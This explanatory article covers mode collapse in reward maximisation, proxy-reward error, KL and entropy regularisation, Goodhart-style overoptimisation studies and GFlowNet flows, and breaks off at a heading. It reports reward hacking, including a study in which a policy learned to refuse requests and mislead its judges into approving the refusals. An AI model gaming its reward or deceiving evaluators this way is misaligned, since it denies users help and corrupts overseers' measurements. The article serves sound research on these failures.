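# Why maximising a proxy reward collapses onto one solution, and what sampling in proportion to reward changes

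## Proxy rewards, policies and modes, with one small example

In machine learning, mode collapse occurs when a trained system mostly produces one or a few kinds of solution, although other kinds score as well or nearly as well. It can occur wherever a system learns by maximising a score. For example, a language model may keep giving one answer to a question with many good answers, or a program that designs molecules may return near-copies of a single compound. The loss of variety matters most when the score is only a stand-in for what people want, because the top-scoring solution may rank first because of a scoring error.

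Researchers have responded in three ways. Some train systems to produce each solution with probability proportional to its reward, as generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are designed to do. Others keep the usual training, which maximises reward while holding the system close to its starting point, but correct the distribution that training targets. A third group keeps maximising the reward but tries to make it more accurate.

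### Proxy reward and true value

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its output and making high-scoring output more likely. A solution's true value is whether it achieves its purpose, such as whether a drug works, a program does its job, or an answer helps the person who asked. People usually can't measure this during a search, or would need too much time or money to measure it millions of times. The search therefore uses a proxy reward, a score that a computer can produce on demand.

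*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) sorts proxy rewards for language models into three types. The first is a reward model, a network trained on human choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts which answer a person would prefer. The second is a fixed rule that compares the final answer with a known solution, often with extra credit for the right format. The third is another language model that acts as a judge.

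All three make mistakes, including the ones that look objective. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that automatic checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread how an answer is written. Unit tests score computer code on only some of its possible inputs. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the proxy reward but the true value turns out poor. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) write in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that in arguably most problems to which people would want to apply reinforcement learning, the true reward is unobserved and the reward function expresses an imperfect belief about the goal.

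### Policies, modes and the top score

A policy is the probability distribution over solutions from which a trained system samples. For a language model it is the distribution over all possible replies to a prompt. Write π(y) for the probability of solution y and R(y) for its proxy reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward,

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y),

which is a weighted average of the scores, with the probabilities as weights. No weighted average exceeds its largest entry, so a policy that puts all its probability on a top-scoring solution always attains the maximum. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) sets this out in two short lemmas. The expected score is linear in the policy, meaning that a blend of two policies earns the same blend of their scores, and a deterministic policy (one that always gives the same output) reaches the maximum. The conclusion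 carries over to tasks that unfold over many steps, Eysenbach and Levine note, provided the system can observe the full state of its environment.

Because J is linear, the gain from moving a given amount of probability from one solution to a higher-scoring one is constant. Moving one percentage point from a solution that scores 0.9 to one that scores 1.0 raises J by 0.001, whether the lower-scoring solution holds 90% of the probability or 2%. Nothing in J offsets that gain. Probability can be spread across solutions without lowering J only when they tie exactly for the top score, and then every split between them gives the same J.

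A mode is a solution, or a cluster of similar solutions, with high reward or with high probability under the policy. Mode collapse occurs when the reward has several modes but the policy has kept only one or a few of them.

### Four candidates

Suppose a search has only four candidates, with these scores:

| Candidate | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 if sound, 0 if worthless |
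| B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The proxy scores B, C and D correctly. A's score may also be correct, or it may result from a flaw in the proxy, and the search cannot distinguish these cases.

A policy that maximises expected reward always produces A. Reward-proportional sampling divides each reward by the sum of all four, which is 3.0, and so produces A with probability 0.333, B and C with probability 0.300 each, and D with probability 0.067. If A is sound, the maximising policy earns a true value of 1.0 per sample and the proportional one earns

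0.333 × 1.0 + 0.300 × 0.9 + 0.300 × 0.9 + 0.067 × 0.2 = 0.887.

If A is worthless, the first term vanishes, so the maximising policy gets 0 and the proportional one gets 0.553. Spreading the samples therefore lowers the average reward by 0.113 in the good case and raises it by 0.553 in the bad one. Nearly half of the 0.113 loss comes from D, which the proxy correctly scores as poor but proportional sampling still produces one time in fifteen. The protection is also only partial, because a third of the samples are still A.

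The usual way to train a policy towards the maximum reward is a policy gradient method, which samples solutions, raises the probability of those that score above average and lowers the probability of the rest. Ackermann and colleagues weight each sampled answer's contribution to the policy update by its reward minus a baseline, which is the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt. Their method is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm for language models that makes the same comparison within a group of answers.

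Suppose such a method starts with 25% probability on each candidate. The average reward is 0.75, so A, B and C all score above average and take probability from D. As D loses probability, the average rises. Once A is more than seven times as probable as D, the average exceeds 0.9, so B and C are now below average even though their scores haven't changed. From then on, the updates on average move probability from B and C to A, until A has practically all of it.

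The push on a solution also scales with how often the policy already produces it, so other starting points can make the path worse. Shang and colleagues proved that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time with the policy concentrated on a solution that has a mediocre proxy reward but starts out more likely than the best one.

### The entropy bonus, the KL penalty and the Boltzmann distribution

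One standard remedy is to pay the policy for staying random. The entropy of a policy,

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y),

is zero when one solution is certain and reaches its largest value, the logarithm of the number of solutions, when all are equally likely. (Logarithms here are natural ones, so for four candidates the largest value is 1.386.) An entropy bonus adds βH(π) to the expected reward, where β, the regularisation strength, sets how much randomness is worth. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) gives the two properties that matter here. Plain maximisation returns as the strength goes to zero; and the slope of the entropy becomes infinite where any probability reaches zero, so that the first sliver of probability on a neglected candidate adds more to the objective than any finite gap in reward takes away. With a bonus of any size, the best policy leaves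 no candidate out entirely.

A short argument gives the form of that policy. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one solution to another cannot improve the objective, and this requires R(y) − β log π(y) to have the same value for every solution. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(R(y)/β) over all solutions and makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann distribution. It resembles reward-proportional sampling, but probability follows the exponential of the reward, and β decides how steeply.

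How much more likely A is than B depends strongly on β. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.1 between A and B makes A e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as B. At β = 0.01, the same gap makes A e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely. The table below adds β = 1 for comparison and gives the true value per sample in the last two columns.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Value if A is sound | Value if A is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
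| Maximising | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Reward-proportional | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.887 | 0.553 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.307 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.138 | 0.834 | 0.527 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.0002 | 0.957 | 0.381 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | under 10⁻³⁴ | 1.000 | 0.0001 |

At β = 0.1, the policy still produces B or C in 42% of samples and almost never produces D. At β = 0.01, A accounts for over 99.9% of samples, and the bonus makes no practical difference. Actual training often uses even smaller values of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better solution more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if the two differ only in reward.

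Language-model training more often uses a different term, the KL penalty. It subtracts from the expected reward β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before reward training:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The best policy is now proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), a Boltzmann distribution weighted by each solution's probability under the reference. If the reference is uniform, the penalty and the entropy bonus differ only by a constant, as *Will it Blend?* (2018) notes, so the table also holds for this KL penalty.

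The penalty is meant to keep a model's language coherent and to guard against a bad proxy. A reward model learns from answers that the original model wrote, so it is most reliable on similar answers. But the penalty also slows learning, and Ackermann and colleagues report that recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped it, including those for the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo. They add that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far the policy can move but training still maximises the same faulty score within that limit. In the example with four candidates, A has the highest proxy reward whatever the value of β.

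### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and much of the argument about collapse depends on the order of the two distributions. Let p be a target distribution and q the distribution that training adjusts. The reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages log(q/p) over samples from q. The forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages log(p/q) over samples from p. The penalty above is a reverse KL, with the policy as q and the reference as p.

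If the target is reward-proportional sampling and the policy has collapsed to always producing A, the reverse KL is log(1/0.333), about 1.10. Only A enters the calculation because the policy never produces anything else, so the value would be the same whether the remaining two thirds of the target's probability were on one other candidate or spread over a thousand. The forward KL is infinite because the target produces B in 30% of samples and the policy gives B zero probability.

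The textbook account of the difference comes from variational inference, a technique for replacing a complicated distribution with a simpler one. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) describes this as choosing a family of manageable distributions, then finding the member with the smallest KL divergence to the target. Reverse KL is the standard choice for a practical reason. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) explains that reverse KL suits a target we can evaluate at any point without knowing its partition function, whereas forward KL suits a target we can sample from. A search guided by a reward has the first kind of target. It can score any candidate, but outside toy examples it cannot add up the scores of all possible molecules or sentences.

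In *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work through a case where the target has two equal peaks, at μ₁ and μ₂ with the same variance σ², and the chosen family contains only single bell curves (normal distributions). Minimising forward KL gives the curve the same mean and variance as the whole target, so it sits midway between the peaks with variance σ² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4. Minimising reverse KL has no such simple formula, but when the peaks are well apart, one local optimum lies close to each peak, with a variance close to σ².

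With peaks at −3 and 3 and a variance of 1, the forward solution is a curve centred on 0 with variance 10. The two candidate fits then have these divergences from the target:

| Fitted curve | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| On one peak (mean 3, variance 1) | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Across both (mean 0, variance 10) | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The broad curve does badly on reverse KL because it puts much of its probability where the target has little. About a quarter of its samples fall within one unit of 0, compared with 2% of the target's. The narrow curve does badly on forward KL because half of the target's samples come from a peak where the curve has almost no probability. Neither fit is good, because the narrow curve misses half of the solutions and the broad curve is centred between the peaks, where there are hardly any.

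The 0.69 in the table is log 2, and *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, derives the general rule. When the peaks of a target do not overlap, a distribution that matches exactly one of them has a reverse KL of −log(w), where w is that peak's share of the target. If a family can match only one peak, minimising reverse KL therefore selects the largest, with no separate penalty for missing the others. This is why reverse KL is often called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

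The illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. One bell curve cannot match both peaks, so the direction of the divergence determines how the fit differs from the target. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a flexible distribution, with a separate adjustable probability for every outcome, and both directions led to a close fit of the whole target. A policy over A, B, C and D is flexible in this way. It can match the proportions 0.333, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.067 exactly, which makes both the reverse and the forward divergence zero.

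## Why the highest-scoring solution is the most exposed to errors in the proxy

Write the proxy reward of a solution as its true value V plus an error X:

R = V + X.

A solution can rank first because V is high, X is high, or both. Picking the top scorer therefore selects partly for error, even when the proxy is right on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates what the item is worth. If candidate A in the earlier example is worthless, it is the extreme case, because its whole score is error.

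### How much of the top score is error

Suppose the true values of the candidates follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the errors follow another one, independent of the first. The proxy scores then have variance 2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × √2 = 4.58 on the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula that splits this score. With both means at zero, it is

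E[V | R = r] = r × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

When true value and error have equal variances, each contributes an average of 2.29 to the winner's score. Errors average zero across all 1,000 candidates, but picking the highest score favours candidates with positive errors.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates, and for a noisier proxy whose errors have variance 4.

| Candidates | Winner's score (error variance 1) | Its true value | Winner's score (error variance 4) | Its true value |
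|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 10.88 | 2.18 |

With the noisier proxy, the winning solution has a higher score but a lower true value. Under either proxy, a longer search widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value.

Expected true value still rises with the score, so the top scorer is the best single choice. A candidate that scores 4.0 under the first proxy has an expected true value of 2.0, while a random candidate has 0. Ranking by true value would have found a candidate worth 3.24, but nobody can do that during the search. An inflated score is therefore a reason to discount the score, but not by itself a reason to stop maximising. Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that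 adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Maximising the proxy becomes a bad idea only if, among the very highest scores, expected true value stops rising with the score or falls. This depends on how often very large errors occur and which solutions they affect.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks at least exponentially fast as x grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and so is the distribution of adult heights, where nobody is ten times as tall as the average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a single day's gain or loss can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

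This difference affects how much each of two independent quantities contributes to a very large sum. Two normal quantities with equal variances usually contribute about half each, as in the table above. If only one is heavy-tailed, it usually contributes nearly all of the sum, and the other has an ordinary value. So when true values are light-tailed and errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme proxy score most likely belongs to an ordinary solution with a very large error.

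*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves theorems about this for training with a KL penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper's favourable result assumes that error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and that true value has no upper limit. Under those conditions, the expected true value of the best policy grows without limit as the regularisation strength β goes to zero, even though some of the optimisation goes into increasing the error.

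If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true value is light-tailed, that small divergence also keeps expected true value close to its original level. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the policy does no better than the reference policy, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

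The proof builds such a policy directly. Take all the outputs with a reward above some high threshold t, and let q be their total probability under the reference policy. Raise that probability to p = c/t, where c is a constant, and scale down everything else to make room. The boosted outputs each earn more than t and appear c/t of the time, so they contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL cost of the change is

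p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

As t grows, p shrinks and the second term vanishes. The first term is a race between p, which falls like 1/t, and log(p/q), which grows as the outputs become rarer under the reference. In a heavy tail q falls slowly enough that the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the cost goes to zero. Here are the costs for c = 10, with one heavy tail (q = 1/t³) and one light tail (q = e⁻ᵗ):

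| Threshold t | Share of boosted outputs | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The policies in every row raise the average reward by at least 10. In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy does this by changing one output in 100,000, which barely increases the KL penalty. With the light tail, the same gain brings a KL penalty of about 10 at every threshold.

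The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow large, so true value could also rise. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a set level, as some projects do by adjusting β during training. Once the average reward is large, making the errors more severe raises the reward more than improving the answers does. A bounded reward, such as a checker that returns 0 or 1, rules out this particular failure because no error can be arbitrarily large.

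The same problem can arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also studied a simpler kind of optimisation, which accepts only solutions with a proxy score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted solutions returns to the population average as the threshold rises. The very top scorers are then no better on average than random candidates, and solutions with good but unremarkable scores are better on average than both.

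### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They ran both models on long strings of random tokens, and also ran Starling on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on the random strings were harder to classify.

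Random samples give little information about the extreme end of a distribution, so the researchers also searched for token strings with unusually high rewards. The best string they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it for 1% of outputs would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). That is more than picking the best of a million samples would produce, and it would raise the average reward by only 0.026. The search therefore found no sign that these reward models allow the high reward at low KL divergence described in the proof. However, it covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

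The favourable theorem requires errors that are both light-tailed and independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues say independence probably fails in practice. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true quality fell under strong optimisation. Independent, light-tailed errors cannot cause such a fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the largest errors occur on poor answers.

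### Errors that depend on true value

Independence is a strong assumption, and some weaker assumptions that sound sufficient are not. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is standard normal and the proxy is unbiased at every level of true value. Mediocre candidates, with true values between −1 and 1, get normal errors with variance 4, and the proxy scores all others exactly. Because the errors spread twice as widely as the true values, a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a lucky error than from an excellent candidate. The average true value of the top scorers therefore stays between −1 and 1, however hard the search selects.

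Correlation alone does not have this effect. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let true value and error be jointly normal with covariance c. The share of an extreme score that is true value becomes

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

With equal variances, this share is one half for any c, except under a perfect negative correlation, where all scores are equal. They prove that true value grows without limit whenever it varies more than the error does. The share can be negative only when the error varies more than true value and is strongly negatively correlated with it. In that case, raising the score lowers true value from the start. True value cannot first rise and then fall in the normally distributed case, because it is a linear function of the score.

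Average true value falls to its minimum only under a different kind of dependence between error and true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form. In their example, true value is never negative and averages 1, the error is heavy-tailed, and the largest errors tend to fall on the solutions with the lowest true value. As selection by the proxy gets stricter, the average true value of the selected solutions goes to zero, the lowest value possible. It falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter, so tail weight alone does not determine how bad the outcome is when error and true value are linked.

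Such errors can be hard to notice beforehand. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, describe a model with one good output and many bad ones. The good output has a true value of 0 and the judge scores it 0. The bad ones have a true value of −1, but the judge gives them a positive score. Let that score be 1, and let the base model produce a bad output 1% of the time. On samples from the base model, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.04, so it looks well calibrated. Training with a KL penalty then raises the share of bad outputs as follows:

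| Regularisation strength β | Share of bad outputs | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1% | −0.01 |
| 1 | 2.7% | −0.03 |
| 0.2 | 60% | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | −0.996 |

Optimisation does harm here by moving probability towards the outputs that the judge overrates, even though no error is large and none of the distributions has a heavy tail.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes the same idea to its limit. It studies an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy defined over outcomes. In its model, most possible outcomes are worth far less to the designer than those that random or simple behaviour would produce. The maximising agent does worse than this baseline unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. For example, an untrained humanoid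 robot falls over and does no harm, whereas a superintelligent one maximising an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to increase that reward. The paper also proves that the right limit on the agent's capability produces valuable outcomes, so moderate optimisation can still work well. These results hold under stated conditions, and how closely real training meets them is open to argument.

### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

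Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the rise and fall. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

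The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher peaks.

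They argue that the ordinary selection effect, as in the normal case, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but cannot make it fall. They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

In these experiments a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

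### What later measurements added

The 2022 study did not find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one, using a model close to the worked example above, in which an optimiser picks among independent normal draws with limited information about which is better. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Beyond K ≈ log M, the optimiser has no more information to use. Ten times as much data raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence.

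They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the predicted form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

Other studies replaced the reward model with a language model acting as judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained three language models against judges that give a score without reasoning first. By the end of training, every model scored high with its own judge and poorly with the gold judge. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak score from the gold judge and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it. A KL penalty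 did not prevent it either.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) rated creative-writing policies by Elo, the system used for chess players. One policy, trained against a judge that reasons before answering, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not reliably predict how good a policy it would train. A version of the reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. This fits the argument about rare errors, since a fixed test contains mostly ordinary answers and optimisation moves the policy away from them.

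Their results also show that less regularisation can help. With a judge that answers directly, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so that proxy was still a useful guide at the weakest setting they tried. However, the high ratings came without variety. In one run, 94% of the outputs from the best-rated version of the policy began with the same line.

In mathematics, a judge's verdicts can be checked against an objectively correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school-level problems against language-model judges. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy did not rise by more than 0.04 in any of 12 combinations of model and judge. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.054, so that model was able to improve, but training against the judges mostly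 failed to produce the improvement. The smaller model did not detectably improve even when rewarded for correct answers, so its results are less informative about the judges.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee that accuracy improves with the proxy reward either. In an experiment on legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45 while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. That measurement used only 84 questions, but on a larger set of 320, the fully trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

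The decline does not always happen. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns for best-of-n: true value can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that no other pattern can occur, but that holds only if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these patterns in a robotics experiment. A robot policy proposed up to 75 candidate actions at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors chose among them. Over all 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator. On some tasks, more candidates made the results worse. When noise was added to the predicted positions of objects, success at handing over a soda can fell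 from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, although each figure comes from only ten attempts. With more candidates, the simulator also chose more unsafe actions that it had predicted to be safe.

In most of the language-model studies, the "true" score comes from another model, the gold judge. This is a weakness, because the gold score can keep rising while the true value falls. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason before scoring. These policies also scored highly with the gold judge, so they appeared to have escaped overoptimisation. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one of the most successful policies had learned to refuse requests and to write text that misled the judges into approving the refusal.

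## The case for sampling in proportion to reward

A drug candidate has to pass a series of tests, each slower and more expensive than the one before. A docking program, which estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a target protein, needs about 30 seconds of processor time. A test on living cells needs a laboratory, and a clinical trial takes years. Bengio, Jain and colleagues proposed GFlowNets with this sequence in mind in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021). Each test is only a proxy for the next, so they want a search to produce a varied batch of good candidates, with the final choice based on the more expensive test.

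### A cheap score before an expensive test

Bengio and colleagues write that diversity matters most when the scoring procedure is itself uncertain, as in docking simulations and cell tests. In their online summary of the work, they explain that because the simulations behind the reward are imprecise, "we do not care about the maximizer as RL [reinforcement learning] methods would". They want a set of "good enough" candidates to send to a laboratory test.

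In the example with four candidates, proportional sampling lowered the average true value by 0.113 when A was sound. That average matters less to a laboratory that tests ten samples, because it can keep the best and discard the rest. Ten proportional draws include A with probability 0.983 and B or C with probability 0.9999. If the laboratory's tests are accurate, the best candidate in the batch is worth 0.998 on average when A is sound and 0.900 when A is worthless. The maximising policy draws A all ten times, so its best candidate is worth 1 when A is sound and 0 when A is worthless.

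A maximising search could instead return its ten highest-scoring distinct candidates, but if these are minor variations on A, they probably share its flaw. Other methods build variety into a batch by comparing its members, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the computation needed to compare pairs grows at least as fast as the square of the batch size. Some biological methods can test 100,000 candidates at once, and a batch of that size contains about 5 billion pairs. A proportional sampler draws each candidate independently, so the computation grows only linearly with batch size.

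Variety also helps to improve the proxy. In the procedure that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, the proxy is a model that learns to predict test results from the data so far. A generator proposes a batch that the model rates highly, the laboratory tests the batch, and the model learns from the results. Testing ten near-copies of one molecule teaches it little about any other kind. They warn that if the generator explores too little, the proxy will "only give useful learning signals around the discovered modes".

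In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) call this benefit "robustness to proxy misspecification". They cite its use in scheduling computer operations, where researchers quickly estimate a schedule's running time before testing it on real hardware. They also suggest adding a bonus to the reward where the proxy's prediction is uncertain, so that the search visits more informative candidates.

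The variety comes entirely from random sampling. *GFlowNet Foundations* explains that a GFlowNet draws its samples independently and gives some probability to candidates that score below the best. Unlike some evolutionary methods, it has no mechanism for making the members of a batch differ from one another.

### Building objects as a flow

Proportional sampling is easy with four candidates, but the molecule problem in the 2021 paper has up to 10¹⁶ possible states, too many to list. The established method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from one candidate and makes small random changes. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that ensures it eventually visits every candidate in proportion to its reward. If a long stretch of poor candidates separates two modes, MCMC can take exponentially long to cross between them.

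A GFlowNet does most of its computation during training, then builds each new sample from scratch in a single pass. The network can also generalise from the modes it has found to similar ones it has not yet visited. This generalisation works only if the modes have something in common. *GFlowNet Foundations* acknowledges that if the modes are placed at random, there is no reason to expect a GFlowNet to do much better than MCMC.

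Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) illustrate the construction in a tutorial with a toy boat made of Lego bricks. Each state is a partly built boat, and each action adds a brick until an exit action ends the construction and the boat receives its reward. Construction never returns to an earlier state. Adding the same bricks in different orders can produce the same boat, so several routes through the states can lead to one object.

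For example, suppose an object consists of two tiles, each red (R) or blue (B), and their order doesn't matter. There are six states: the empty start, the partial objects R and B, and the finished objects RR, RB and BB. RR, RB and BB have rewards of 3, 2 and 5, so their target probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. RB can be built in two ways, because either tile can come first.

Now imagine water flowing through this network from the start to the finished objects. Each finished object drains an amount equal to its reward, and whatever flows into a partial object must flow out again. These flows obey both rules:

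| State | Flow in | Flow out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 (the source) | 4 to R, 6 to B |
| R | 4 | 3 to RR, 1 to RB |
| B | 6 | 1 to RB, 5 to BB |
| RR | 3 | 3 (its reward) |
| RB | 1 from R, 1 from B | 2 (its reward) |
| BB | 5 | 5 (its reward) |

The policy chooses each action in proportion to the flow along it. From the start, it adds a red tile with probability 4/10 and a blue one with probability 6/10. From R, it adds a second red tile with probability 3/4 and a blue one with probability 1/4. From B, it adds a second blue tile with probability 5/6 and a red one with probability 1/6. The finished objects then have these probabilities:

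- RR: 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3
- RB: 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.2
- BB: 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5

These are the target probabilities. Bengio and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every such network. Write F(s) for the flow through state s, F(s→s′) for the flow along the step from s to s′, and Z for the flow out of the start. The claim is that the policy passes through each state with probability F(s)/Z. This is true of the start, where the flow is Z and the probability is 1. Suppose it is also true of every state from which a single step leads to s′. The probability of reaching s′ is then a sum over those states, in which F(s) cancels:

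Σ (F(s)/Z) × (F(s→s′)/F(s)) = Σ F(s→s′)/Z = F(s′)/Z.

So the claim holds for s′ too and, by repeating the argument, for every state in the network. The flow through a finished object x is its reward R(x), so the policy produces x with probability R(x)/Z. These probabilities add up to one, so Z is the sum of all the rewards. Learning the flows therefore also gives the partition function Z, without listing the objects.

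The rewards do not fully determine the flows. In the example, RB's whole flow of 2 could come through R, which would put 5 units through each partial object and still give the probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Designers can leave the split to training or fix it themselves, for instance by dividing an object's flow equally among its possible predecessors.

### Objects with several routes

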